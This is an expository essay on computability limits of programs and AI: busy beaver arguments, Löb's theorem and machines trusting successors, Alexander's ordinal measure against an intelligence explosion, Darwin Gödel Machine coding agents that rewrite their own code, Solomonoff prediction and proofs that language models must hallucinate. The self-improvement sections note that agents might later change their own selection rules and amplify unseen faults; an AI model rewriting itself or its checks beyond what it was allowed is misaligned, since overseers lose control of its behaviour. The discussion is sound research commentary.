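Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues used Radó's problem to argue against mechanism in *A New Gödelian Argument for Hypercomputing Minds Based on the Busy Beaver Problem* (2006). Their version of the function counts the 1s left on the tape instead of the steps. Their main premise is that if people can determine the value for n states, they can eventually determine it for n + 1. People have determined the value for one state, so by mathematical induction they can determine all the values. No program can do this, so Bringsjord and colleagues infer that people do more than compute. They presented the argument as formidable but not conclusive.

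The history gives the premise some support. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless", and Allen Brady published its solution twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states, but it has since been proved. Blanchard and colleagues now predict, partly as a joke about this tradition, that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

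But these successes cover only a few values of n, and the premise is about all of them. A mechanist who thinks that people's mathematical output matches some formal system that proves only truths will expect people to get stuck at some n, although nobody can say which, and so will reject the premise. To accept it for every n, one must already believe that no such system matches people's mathematical output, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

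The argument also depends heavily on the word "eventually". The step from four states to five took more than 40 years and relied on computers. The search for six states involves about 33 billion machines after the same kind of reduction, compared with 181 million for five. By 215 states at the latest, people would need axioms beyond ZFC and good reasons to believe them. They may find such axioms, since mathematicians already study stronger systems, but the five known values are no evidence that they could do so at every later stage.

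## Whether learning, self-modification, chance or outside input frees a machine from its program

Some people think programs cannot be intelligent because they follow fixed rules, whereas intelligence has to go beyond rules. The forum post *AI is not enough* argues for this with a regress. To find an algorithm that solves a problem, we need either another algorithm or something non-algorithmic. If we use another algorithm, we must first find that one too, and so on. The chain must start somewhere, so the post concludes that it starts with something non-algorithmic, on which artificial intelligence will always depend. The post adds that nobody can derive the axioms of arithmetic from anything weaker, and that a program can never go beyond the axioms it already has.

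One commenter answers that a single non-algorithmic step at the beginning would end the regress, and algorithms could still make every later improvement. Another points out that the regress applies equally to non-algorithmic methods, because someone has to find those too.

### Two senses of "algorithm"

A third commenter separates two senses of "algorithm". In the first sense, an algorithm is a technique, such as long multiplication, that provably does a stated task, perhaps with a known margin of error. In the second, it is any process that someone can describe exactly and that sometimes finishes. A rule of thumb for choosing chess moves is an algorithm only in the second sense, since a program can follow it but nobody has proved that it wins. The difference depends partly on what we know, because code that nobody understands becomes an algorithm in the first sense once someone works out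 what it does and why.

A program could design an intelligent machine even if no technique for doing so is guaranteed to work. The commenter imagines a program that changes code at random, tests the results in a closed environment and searches for proofs about them. It might eventually print an algorithm and a proof that the algorithm does what someone asked for. Success would not be guaranteed, but it isn't guaranteed for human inventors either.

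Fixed rules can also produce new rules. A processor that adds only 32-digit binary numbers can add numbers of any length by working through them piece by piece. Similarly, the program that lists the systems T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on follows one rule and adds a new axiom at every stage. By Gödel's second theorem, T(n) does not prove Con(T(n)), so the new axiom does not follow from the old ones, contrary to the post's objection that a program can only derive such axioms from earlier ones.

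Turing wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence", and he called the missing ingredient initiative. Ammon takes this to mean that Turing thought no program could fully represent intelligence, but Turing went on to propose finding out what initiative is in people and trying to copy it in machines.

### A program that rewrites itself

Suppose a machine starts with program p₀, and after each task a rule R uses the current program and the record of past events to produce the next program, p₁, p₂ and so on. If R is computable, one fixed program can carry out the whole process. It stores the current program as data, runs it as a universal machine would, applies R to produce the next one, and repeats. R can even change itself if its own text is part of the data. The theorems about programs therefore apply to the whole process.

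*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about language models on the grounds that, at any instant, a model has fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), fixed rules and a fixed input. Further training produces a new system, and the paper's theorem about the limits of finite systems applies to that one too. But each version may fail at a different task, so this doesn't show that any one task is beyond all of them. Proving a limit on the whole series requires a single program that generates every version, and such a program exists only if the training data also come from a computable source.

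The paper also claims that an AI system could check a theorem about its own limits but never originate it. This is hard to accept, because a program that can check proofs can also search for them. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, although the search may take far longer than the age of the universe.

The main benefit of a program rewriting itself is speed. By replacing a slow method with a fast one, it may finish in an hour what would have taken centuries. The theorems about diagonalisation do not cover this difference.

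### Chance

Endless coin tosses will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program prints, but we cannot choose which sequence it will be. A more useful question is whether a coin can help a machine compute a particular function that no ordinary program computes.

Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that if a machine with a fair coin has any fixed positive probability of computing a function, an ordinary program can compute the function too.

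Suppose the chance that a run gets every value of a function f right is one in a million. A standard theorem about probability shows that after some finite series of tosses, the chance of success is more than one half. An ordinary program can have this series built in, even if we do not know which series it is. To work out f(7), the program simulates every possible continuation of the tosses in parallel and waits until continuations with more than half of the total probability have given the same answer. That answer must be f(7), because more than half of the continuations get every value right.

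The theorem is about getting every value right in the same run. A coin toss has a one-half chance of correctly answering whether a given program halts, but the probability that a series of tosses gives the right answer for every program is zero.

The theorem also holds for a biased coin if a program can compute the bias. Suppose instead that the binary digits of the probability of heads encode the solution to the halting problem. A machine could toss the coin many times to estimate this probability ever more precisely and, with high probability, find the answers. It would get them from the information in the coin's bias, not from the randomness of the tosses.

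### Answers that may change

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold published separate papers on procedures that may change their answers. Such a *trial-and-error procedure* succeeds if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its last answer is right.

The halting problem has a simple solution of this kind. The procedure prints "runs for ever", starts running the program, and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. For the program that searches for a whole-number square root, the procedure changes its answer on input 9 but never on input 10. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right.

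However, the procedure gives no signal that an answer is final. If some program could always signal this correctly, we could wait for the signal and read off the answer. That would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

The search for busy beaver numbers shows how much this matters. A program can run all the five-state machines side by side and keep reporting the longest run among those that have stopped. The reported number will eventually reach BB(5) and never change again. Marxen and Buntrock found that number 35 years before anyone proved it was final.

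Trial-and-error procedures solve exactly the problems that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve. They therefore still have limits. For example, none of them can determine, for every program, whether that program gives an answer on every input.

Allowing revisions adds this power without any change to the machine, since an ordinary short program can carry out the procedure. We change only which of its statements we count as its output. Lucas's argument requires a program that lists everything the machine finally asserts, but no program lists all the statements "this program runs for ever" that the procedure above makes and never retracts. Turing's reply that an intelligent machine need not be infallible therefore has an exact counterpart here, although a reasoner of this kind often cannot know whether its present answer is its last.

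### Outside input

A program that copies its input needs only one line. If we connect it to a thermometer, it will print a temperature record that no program of that length is likely to print without input.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose an isolated program 10,000 bits long prints a million bits. The complexity of that output is at most a little more than 10,000 bits, because the program and an instruction about when to stop are enough to reproduce it. If the program can also read the results of a million coin tosses, its output can have a complexity of about a million bits. A machine that learns from data can likewise end up with far more information than its original program contained.

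Ammon argued in 2009 that ordinary computers interacting with their environment can in principle exceed any machine completely specified in advance. This is true if the environment supplies something no program could generate. If a program could generate everything the environment contributes, one larger program could simulate both the computer and its environment. Nobody has found a physical source that reliably answers every case of the halting problem.

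*AI is not enough* accepts that a program could get new axioms from its users, but says the program would then no longer be a self-contained intelligence. By that standard people are not self-contained either, since children learn to count from other people. A fair comparison between people and machines would therefore allow the machine a teacher too.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Before a machine rewrites itself, it could try to prove that the new version will be trustworthy. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this difficult. Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let P be any sentence. T proves "if T proves P, then P" only if T proves P.

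The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Let T* be T with the negation of P as an extra axiom. T* then proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T* were inconsistent, T would prove P, because the negation of P would lead to a contradiction. T* can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves that T* is consistent.
4. By the second theorem, T* is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

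In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this theorem to machines that build other machines. A machine that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe might consider building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general proof that all the successor's actions will be safe.

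The machine can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The machine therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if the machine's own axioms state that whatever the weaker system proves is true. But that successor would need to give the next machine a still weaker system, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that can approve very similar agents without end. They found technical ways to do this in some settings, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

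### Alexander's falling measure

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander proves a related limit on chains of machines. He considers ideal machines that know only truths, including every logical consequence of what they know. He imagines them cut off from the world and told to list facts forever, and measures each by the ordinals it can name.

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, explains the measure with simple programs. The program "End" prints nothing and names 0. A program that prints only "End" names 1, and a program that prints only that program names 2. A program that prints all the programs in this series names ω. In general, a program is a name if everything it prints is a name, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than those its outputs name. A machine's measure is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal named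 by a program it knows to be a name.

Suppose machine X builds machine Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every program Y would identify as a name. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that all of P's outputs are names, and therefore that P is a name too. The ordinal that P names is Y's measure, so X's measure is larger. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain of such machines, each building the next, must end.

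Building the child partly at random doesn't help. X can know that the child is truthful only if it knows this about every child it might produce, so every possible child has a smaller measure than X. A machine can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own program and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt proved impossible for such a machine.

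The theorem need not apply to a child with two parents. If each parent writes part of the child's code and keeps that part secret, both may trust the child without either knowing all of its code. Alexander compares this to Darwin's view that no organism fertilises itself for ever. But if a single machine had built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's measure would still be lower than that machine's.

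Alexander takes his result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. The mathematics supports this only weakly. The measure covers one kind of mathematical knowledge, and he allows that a child machine could still be faster and better at solving problems than its parent. The theorem also sets no fixed number of generations after which a chain must end.

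The proof also requires the parent to *know* that its child is truthful, so the theorem does not cover a designer who has good but inconclusive evidence, as human engineers usually do. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify its own generality, or a successor's, over tasks it has not seen, although the agent can still improve on the tasks it has observed.

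### Proofs and tests in self-improving machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a tool for testing code might help a program in one setting but hinder it in another. They built a system that tests each change instead.

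Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agents rewrite this code but leave the language model unchanged. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

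After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added features such as viewing files line by line and making several attempts before choosing the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed.

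The archive can keep agents that score lower than their parents. This proved useful on SWE-bench, where two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents. The changes also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5 per cent with the improved code.

A 2026 successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues), lets an agent study its attempts at two different tasks together, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With a newer language model, scores rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on a similar selection from Polyglot. An earlier method with the same budget reached 73.3 and 77.9 per cent. The SWE-bench gain amounts to only six tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that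 they ran few independent trials.

Löb's theorem does not stop these systems because they never try to prove that a successor is trustworthy, but without a proof they have no guarantee that it is. A change may pass every test and still do harm elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting could amplify faults that the benchmarks miss. Their system is still a program in the exact sense, with random choices and test results as input. They fixed its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, but suggest that future versions might change these too.

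### What a program already contains

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, claim to prove that no algorithm can show functional capabilities that were "not already present in the initial algorithm itself". They conclude that AI models can combine and rearrange existing capabilities but cannot be truly creative in any field.

Whether this is true depends on what "already present" means. If it covers everything a program will eventually produce, the claim is true of any isolated program but not very informative. A program that lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic would already contain every proof in that system that mathematicians might one day find. The five-state champion's ten-entry rule table fixes its running time, but people had to run the machine to learn it.

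The claim that all of a machine's later capabilities were present in its initial program is false if "present" means that the initial program could already use them. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine failed at tasks that its descendants solved. The later agents may have only combined existing capabilities, but every program is a combination of a few basic instructions, and every formal proof is a combination of axioms and rules. If combinations never count as new, no program or proof written by a person is new either.

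*Informal Concepts in Machines* (Ammon, 2010) calls a machine creative if it can use diagonalisation to go beyond any given list of total functions. The resulting function is not on the list, but a machine that has both the list and the diagonal procedure already contains that function in the broad sense.

The limit that Kolmogorov complexity sets on isolated programs makes exact the idea that a program cannot go beyond what it started with. But complexity is a poor measure of creativity, since the results of a million coin tosses have very high complexity and no value. If Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, its first proof has a very short description, "the first proof of Goldbach's conjecture in Peano arithmetic", but finding it would be a major discovery.

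Mappouras and Rossides also discuss what their result means for the origins of human intelligence. If evolution and human brains are computable processes that use chance and outside input, any limit on such processes applies to people too. Exempting people would require separate evidence for the transcendence claim itself, that people exceed every algorithm.

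## Diagonalisation against learners and predictors

Diagonalisation applies even to programs that learn from data, which can pick up patterns their designers never thought of. Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate, and he showed that no rule can do both.

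### Putnam's theorem

Sterkenburg gives a short modern proof. A *predictor* reads a sequence of zeros and ones and, before each new bit, assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. It succeeds on a sequence if its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 as the sequence goes on. A sequence is computable if some program prints it.

For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it fails to predict. Given the bits so far, the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than one half. We choose a bit with such a probability as the next one, and repeat this for ever. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half.

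Some other computable predictor does succeed on this sequence, because a program that can print the sequence can also be used to predict it. The same is true of every computable sequence. So although each computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, there is no single computable sequence on which they all fail.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (ones + 1)/(trials + 2). After eight ones in ten trials, the probability is 9/12. We can build a sequence that this rule predicts badly if we always choose the less likely bit, or 0 when the two are equally likely.

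We can measure how badly the rule does with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the rule gives to the bit that occurs. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for one half and two bits for one quarter.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Its probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
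| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The sequence alternates for ever. Laplace's rule loses about 7.1 bits in the first six steps, whereas a forecaster that gave every bit a probability of one half would lose six. A trivial forecaster that is certain the bits will alternate, starting with 0, would lose nothing. Laplace's rule misses the pattern because it counts the ones and ignores their order.

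### Adding the rival

An obvious repair is to combine Laplace's rule with its rival in a *mixture*. Each starts with a weight of one half, and the mixture's prediction is the weighted average of theirs. After every bit, we multiply each weight by the probability its predictor gave to that bit, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. On 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 the mixture loses just under one bit in total, because the rival soon has nearly all the weight.

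The mixture is also a computable predictor, so it too has a bad sequence. The mixture initially gives 0 a probability of 3/4, so the first bit of the bad sequence is 1. The rival gave 1 a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero. The mixture then predicts exactly as Laplace's rule does, and the construction continues with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and goes on alternating. The mixture loses about 8.1 bits on the first six terms of the sequence.

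A mixture can include infinitely many predictors, as long as their starting weights sum to at most 1. If a program lists the predictors and computes the weights, the mixture is computable and diagonalisation defeats it again. The same regress occurs when patching a list of total procedures.

Mixtures still have a valuable guarantee. Suppose that predictor i has the starting weight w(i). The probability that the mixture gives to any finite sequence is at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives to it. Taking logarithms, we get

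loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/w(i)).

The last term, minus the logarithm of the weight, limits the mixture's *regret*, its extra loss compared with predictor i. For example, a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most ten bits, however long the sequence is. This limit holds for every sequence, whatever its source.

### Solomonoff's and Levin's response

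A mixture of all computable predictors would succeed on every computable sequence. Such a mixture exists mathematically, since there are only as many computable predictors as there are programs. By Putnam's theorem it is not computable, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff noted in 1964. The obstacle is again that no program lists all the total computable functions and nothing else.

Solomonoff proposed another approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. It uses a universal machine that reads coin tosses as its program and prints bits that it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. A program k bits long contributes 2⁻ᵏ to this probability, so a string with a short program gets a much higher value than one with only long programs. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next bit after x by dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x),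 which gives the probability that the bit is 1.

Some of the random programs print a few bits and then run for ever without printing another, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 may add up to less than the probability of x. This makes M a *semi-measure*. M is also *semi-computable*, which means that a program can approach each of its values from below. The program runs more and more of the machine's possible programs for longer and longer, and adds up the contributions of those whose output begins with x.

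Accepting these weaker conditions has the same effect as accepting partial procedures. A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and M is equivalent to a mixture of them all. The mixture is itself in this class, so diagonalisation does not produce a semi-measure outside the class.

But the predictions are ratios, and as a program approaches M(x followed by 1) and M(x) from below, their ratio may rise and fall. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the predictions themselves from below. Suppose one could. We could then print 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeded one half. This would happen eventually, because a sequence that continued with 1s for ever would be computable, and Solomonoff induction succeeds on every computable sequence. We would then print a 0, return to printing 1s until the bound exceeded one half again, and repeat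 this for ever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts its success on every computable sequence.

A trial-and-error procedure can still approximate the predictions, but someone using it must decide when to stop and accept the current estimate. If they use a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, so it predicts badly on some sequence. Avoiding this would require a way of deciding that no program can carry out.

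Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who support the method, write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is solved. His definition shows that succeeding on every computable sequence is a coherent goal, even though no program achieves it. But Putnam asked for a method that someone could follow, and Sterkenburg is right that the definition does not provide one.

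### The trouble with approximations

Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of universal machine. The shortest program for an endless string of zeros may be shorter than the shortest program for ten zeros followed by endless ones on one machine and longer on another, so the two machines can lead to opposite predictions after ten zeros. Defenders reply that the predictions almost surely converge as more bits arrive. Critics also object that the method is not computable, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations.

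Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies conflict. The convergence theorem requires the two predictors to agree about which events have probability zero. All versions of Solomonoff induction do, but their computable approximations may not. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to its own bad sequence, because otherwise its probabilities for the next bits would eventually rise above one half. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will converge. They may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same data.

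We could restrict ourselves to approximations that all rule out the same sequences. But we would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, an assumption that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

One could answer that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that any physical agent, human or artificial, could have uncomputable probabilities. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate it is therefore little help in choosing a method.

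### How complex a general predictor must be

A more modest aim is to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg 2018, first published in 2006) studies programs that predict a definite 0 or 1 at each step. Such a program learns a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure both sequences and predictors.

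Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and then continues with zeros. But learning *all* sequences of up to n bits of complexity requires a predictor with roughly n bits of complexity.

Such a predictor can be built by storing in it the number h of programs of at most n bits that never stop printing. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough bits to include the next one. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Beyond some finite point in the sequence, only the h programs that never stop printing have printed enough bits, and those with different outputs have already diverged, so the predictor makes no more mistakes. Storing h takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor's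 program is short.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. Given any predictor, we can construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every step by printing the opposite of each of its predictions. The program for this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it adds just one instruction, to reverse each bit. Since the predictor fails on this sequence, the sequence must have a complexity above n bits, and the predictor's complexity cannot be much lower.

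Legg's second theorem shows that, once n is large enough, a formal system cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, even though such programs exist. Suppose a system proved this of some program for n equal to one million. A search program could go through the system's proofs until it found this one, then print the predictor. The search program would need to contain only the system's axioms and rules and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. The predictor would therefore have a description far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the previous theorem.

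Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems this begins when n is in the order of 1,000 bits. He states the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof requires a sound one, since a consistent system might wrongly prove that a short program is a powerful predictor. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This seems right if the aim is to predict every sequence up to some high complexity, but mathematicians can still prove more limited guarantees, such as the regret bound for a mixture. The first theorem rules out a short and elegant program that learns every sequence up to a high complexity, but it does not set a fixed limit on what machines can learn, because programs can be long.

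### Where a bad sequence would come from

Whether these limits matter in practice depends partly on how long the bad sequences take to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps from some point on. If the predictor fails to learn a sequence, any program that computes that sequence must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit for infinitely many n. For the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A physical process that printed such a sequence by computing it would soon become impossibly slow.

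However, this simple predictor is far too slow to use, because after 100 bits it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Predictors that people can run have bad sequences that are almost as quick to compute as the predictions themselves, because reversing a bit takes hardly any time. For Laplace's rule, the bad sequence alternates between 0 and 1, a common pattern that day and night also follow.

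The exact diagonal sequence is much less likely to turn up by accident for a more capable predictor. Someone usually has to run the predictor and then respond to its output. A spammer with a copy of an email filter can do this by testing messages until one gets through. People sometimes respond this way unintentionally, for example when a forecast of crowded beaches persuades them to stay at home. The weather does not respond to forecasts, so weather forecasters have no special reason to expect the diagonal sequence for their method.

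Natural processes may be hard to predict for other reasons. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". If a natural sequence is not computable, even Solomonoff's ideal predictor is not guaranteed to succeed. This would limit what anyone could learn from that sequence, and would not depend on a diagonal construction.

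### The proof that language models must hallucinate

Researchers have used the same construction against language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a text or answer questions. These models sometimes *hallucinate*, which usually means that they produce plausible but false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to show that nobody can eliminate this fault. Their proof makes these assumptions:

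- A trained model is a total procedure that turns every input string into an output string.
- Every input has exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function f.
- A model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that of f, whatever kind of mistake it makes.

Suppose a program lists some models, including each model's successive versions during training, and that the models and the possible inputs are numbered from 0. Let f's answer to each input differ from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. If f's answer to input i instead differs from the answers of models 0 to i, every model is wrong infinitely often. The same argument applies to a single model, because the model and its training stages form a list.

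The mathematics is correct, but f has no connection with actual facts. If model 0 answers "Paris" when input 0 asks for the capital of France, the construction may make "Rome" the correct answer. The function f is also computable, so some other program gives the same answer as f to every question. The theorem shows that no model is right in every possible world, but it does not show that a model must be wrong in ours.

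Xu and colleagues infer that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But a theorem about all computable functions does not show that people's questions depend on a function the model gets wrong. Their examples of tasks that language models cannot do are more concrete. A model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length cannot print all strings of n letters made up of a and b, since there are 2ⁿ of them. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion, and no person could write them all down either.

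*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal proof but states that a program can list all computable language models. If "computable" means total, as it does for Xu and colleagues, this is a mistake, because no program can list all and only the total procedures. Such a list does exist mathematically, and diagonalising against it gives a single ground truth on which every model is wrong infinitely often. Like the halting problem, that ground truth is uncomputable, because any program that computed it would be a model with no errors.

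External tools are another difficulty for the claim. Xu and colleagues say their main theorem does not cover a model that can consult a database or a calculator, because the model then learns about the ground truth from something other than training examples. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* claims that adding a program to verify a model's answers only moves the limit elsewhere. Both points are reasonable. A database can correct factual errors, but if one program can simulate the model together with its tools, there is still a ground truth on which that larger program fails.

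### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The theorem shows that a model makes infinitely many errors, but not how often users will meet them. Suppose each user chooses a positive whole number, with a 1/2 chance of choosing 1, a 1/4 chance of choosing 2, a 1/8 chance of choosing 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every number above 20 makes infinitely many errors, but fewer than one user in a million will see one.

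In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any ground truth and any source of questions, enough training examples will almost certainly bring the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. The proof assumes that the training examples all have acceptable answers and come from the same source as users' questions.

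Their method stores every question and answer in the training data, and returns an empty answer to any other question. With enough data, it has stored nearly all the questions people are likely to ask. It needs an enormous amount, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 letters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method, and they show that no method can work with much less data in the worst case unless it makes further assumptions about the ground truth or the source of the questions.

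They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm, including its limited computing time, and not from diagonalisation. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent, but it does not show that a practical model can reach a low error rate. Even rare errors can matter, since one error per million answers means a thousand errors in a billion answers. The average error rate is also a poor guide when someone deliberately looks for questions that a model gets wrong.

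*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the errors of actual models without diagonalisation. When a model cannot tell false statements from true ones, ordinary statistical pressures in training lead it to produce some false ones. The usual tests then reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how existing tests are scored. Their explanation is more useful than the diagonal proof for understanding why today's models hallucinate, because it identifies a cause that people can change.

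### The option of not answering

Many people would not call every wrong answer a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal argument for it, noting that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that whenever a model answers a question outside its training data, some possible ground truth would make the answer wrong. This is also true whenever a person answers a new question.

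*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses established results to describe the trade-off between avoiding errors by not answering and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. It claims no new theorem. A version of the halting argument illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a system predicts whether a program will print "yes" or "no" when given its own number as input, and may also answer "I don't know". We write a program D that takes a program's number, gets the system's prediction about that program, and prints the opposite. If the system answers "I don't know", D prints "yes".

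As in the proof about the halting problem, any prediction the system makes about D itself is wrong. A system that never makes a false prediction must therefore answer "I don't know", and D then prints "yes". Another program can answer the question correctly by running D and reporting the result. So a system that always responds and is never wrong must leave some easy questions unanswered.

### Whether people escape

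A person who sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 will quickly notice the pattern that Laplace's rule misses, but a slightly better program will detect it too, so this gives people no advantage over programs in general. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* accepts the objection that people are finite and so face the same limits as language models, but replies that the limits still matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers.

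Putnam's construction applies to people even if no program can simulate them. Suppose someone states a probability for each new bit, and an opponent always chooses a bit to which the person gave a probability of at most one half. The person will never do better than someone who says "one half" every time. The only difference from the case of a program is that the opponent's sequence may not be computable if the person's predictions aren't.

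So an uncomputable mind could, in principle, succeed on every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does. Putnam comes close to crediting people with this ability, because his first condition on Carnap's rule requires a rule that reconstructs human inductive reasoning to detect every computable pattern eventually. No finite record of successes could establish that people have the ability, and their performance in practice suggests that they lack it. Computers routinely use short programs to generate digits that look like the results of coin tosses. These digits follow a computable pattern, but people who see only the digits can rarely work out what comes next.

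## General methods that survive diagonalisation, and what they cost

Diagonalisation rules out a computable predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence, but not every general method. Some short programs solve all problems of a certain kind, or do almost as well as every rival in a large class. They usually give up speed for this generality, while other general methods give up computability or certainty.

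### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin published a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, it may take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Given such a problem and a program that checks proposed solutions, *Levin search* works as follows:

1. Run every possible program on the problem, side by side, giving each program of k bits a share 2⁻ᵏ of the time.
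2. Whenever a program prints a result, check whether it solves the problem.
3. Stop at the first correct solution.

The shares add up to at most 1 if the programs are in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Nobody has to know in advance which program works. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, if some program of k bits solves the problem, then

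time of Levin search ≤ 2ᵏ × (time of that program, including the check).

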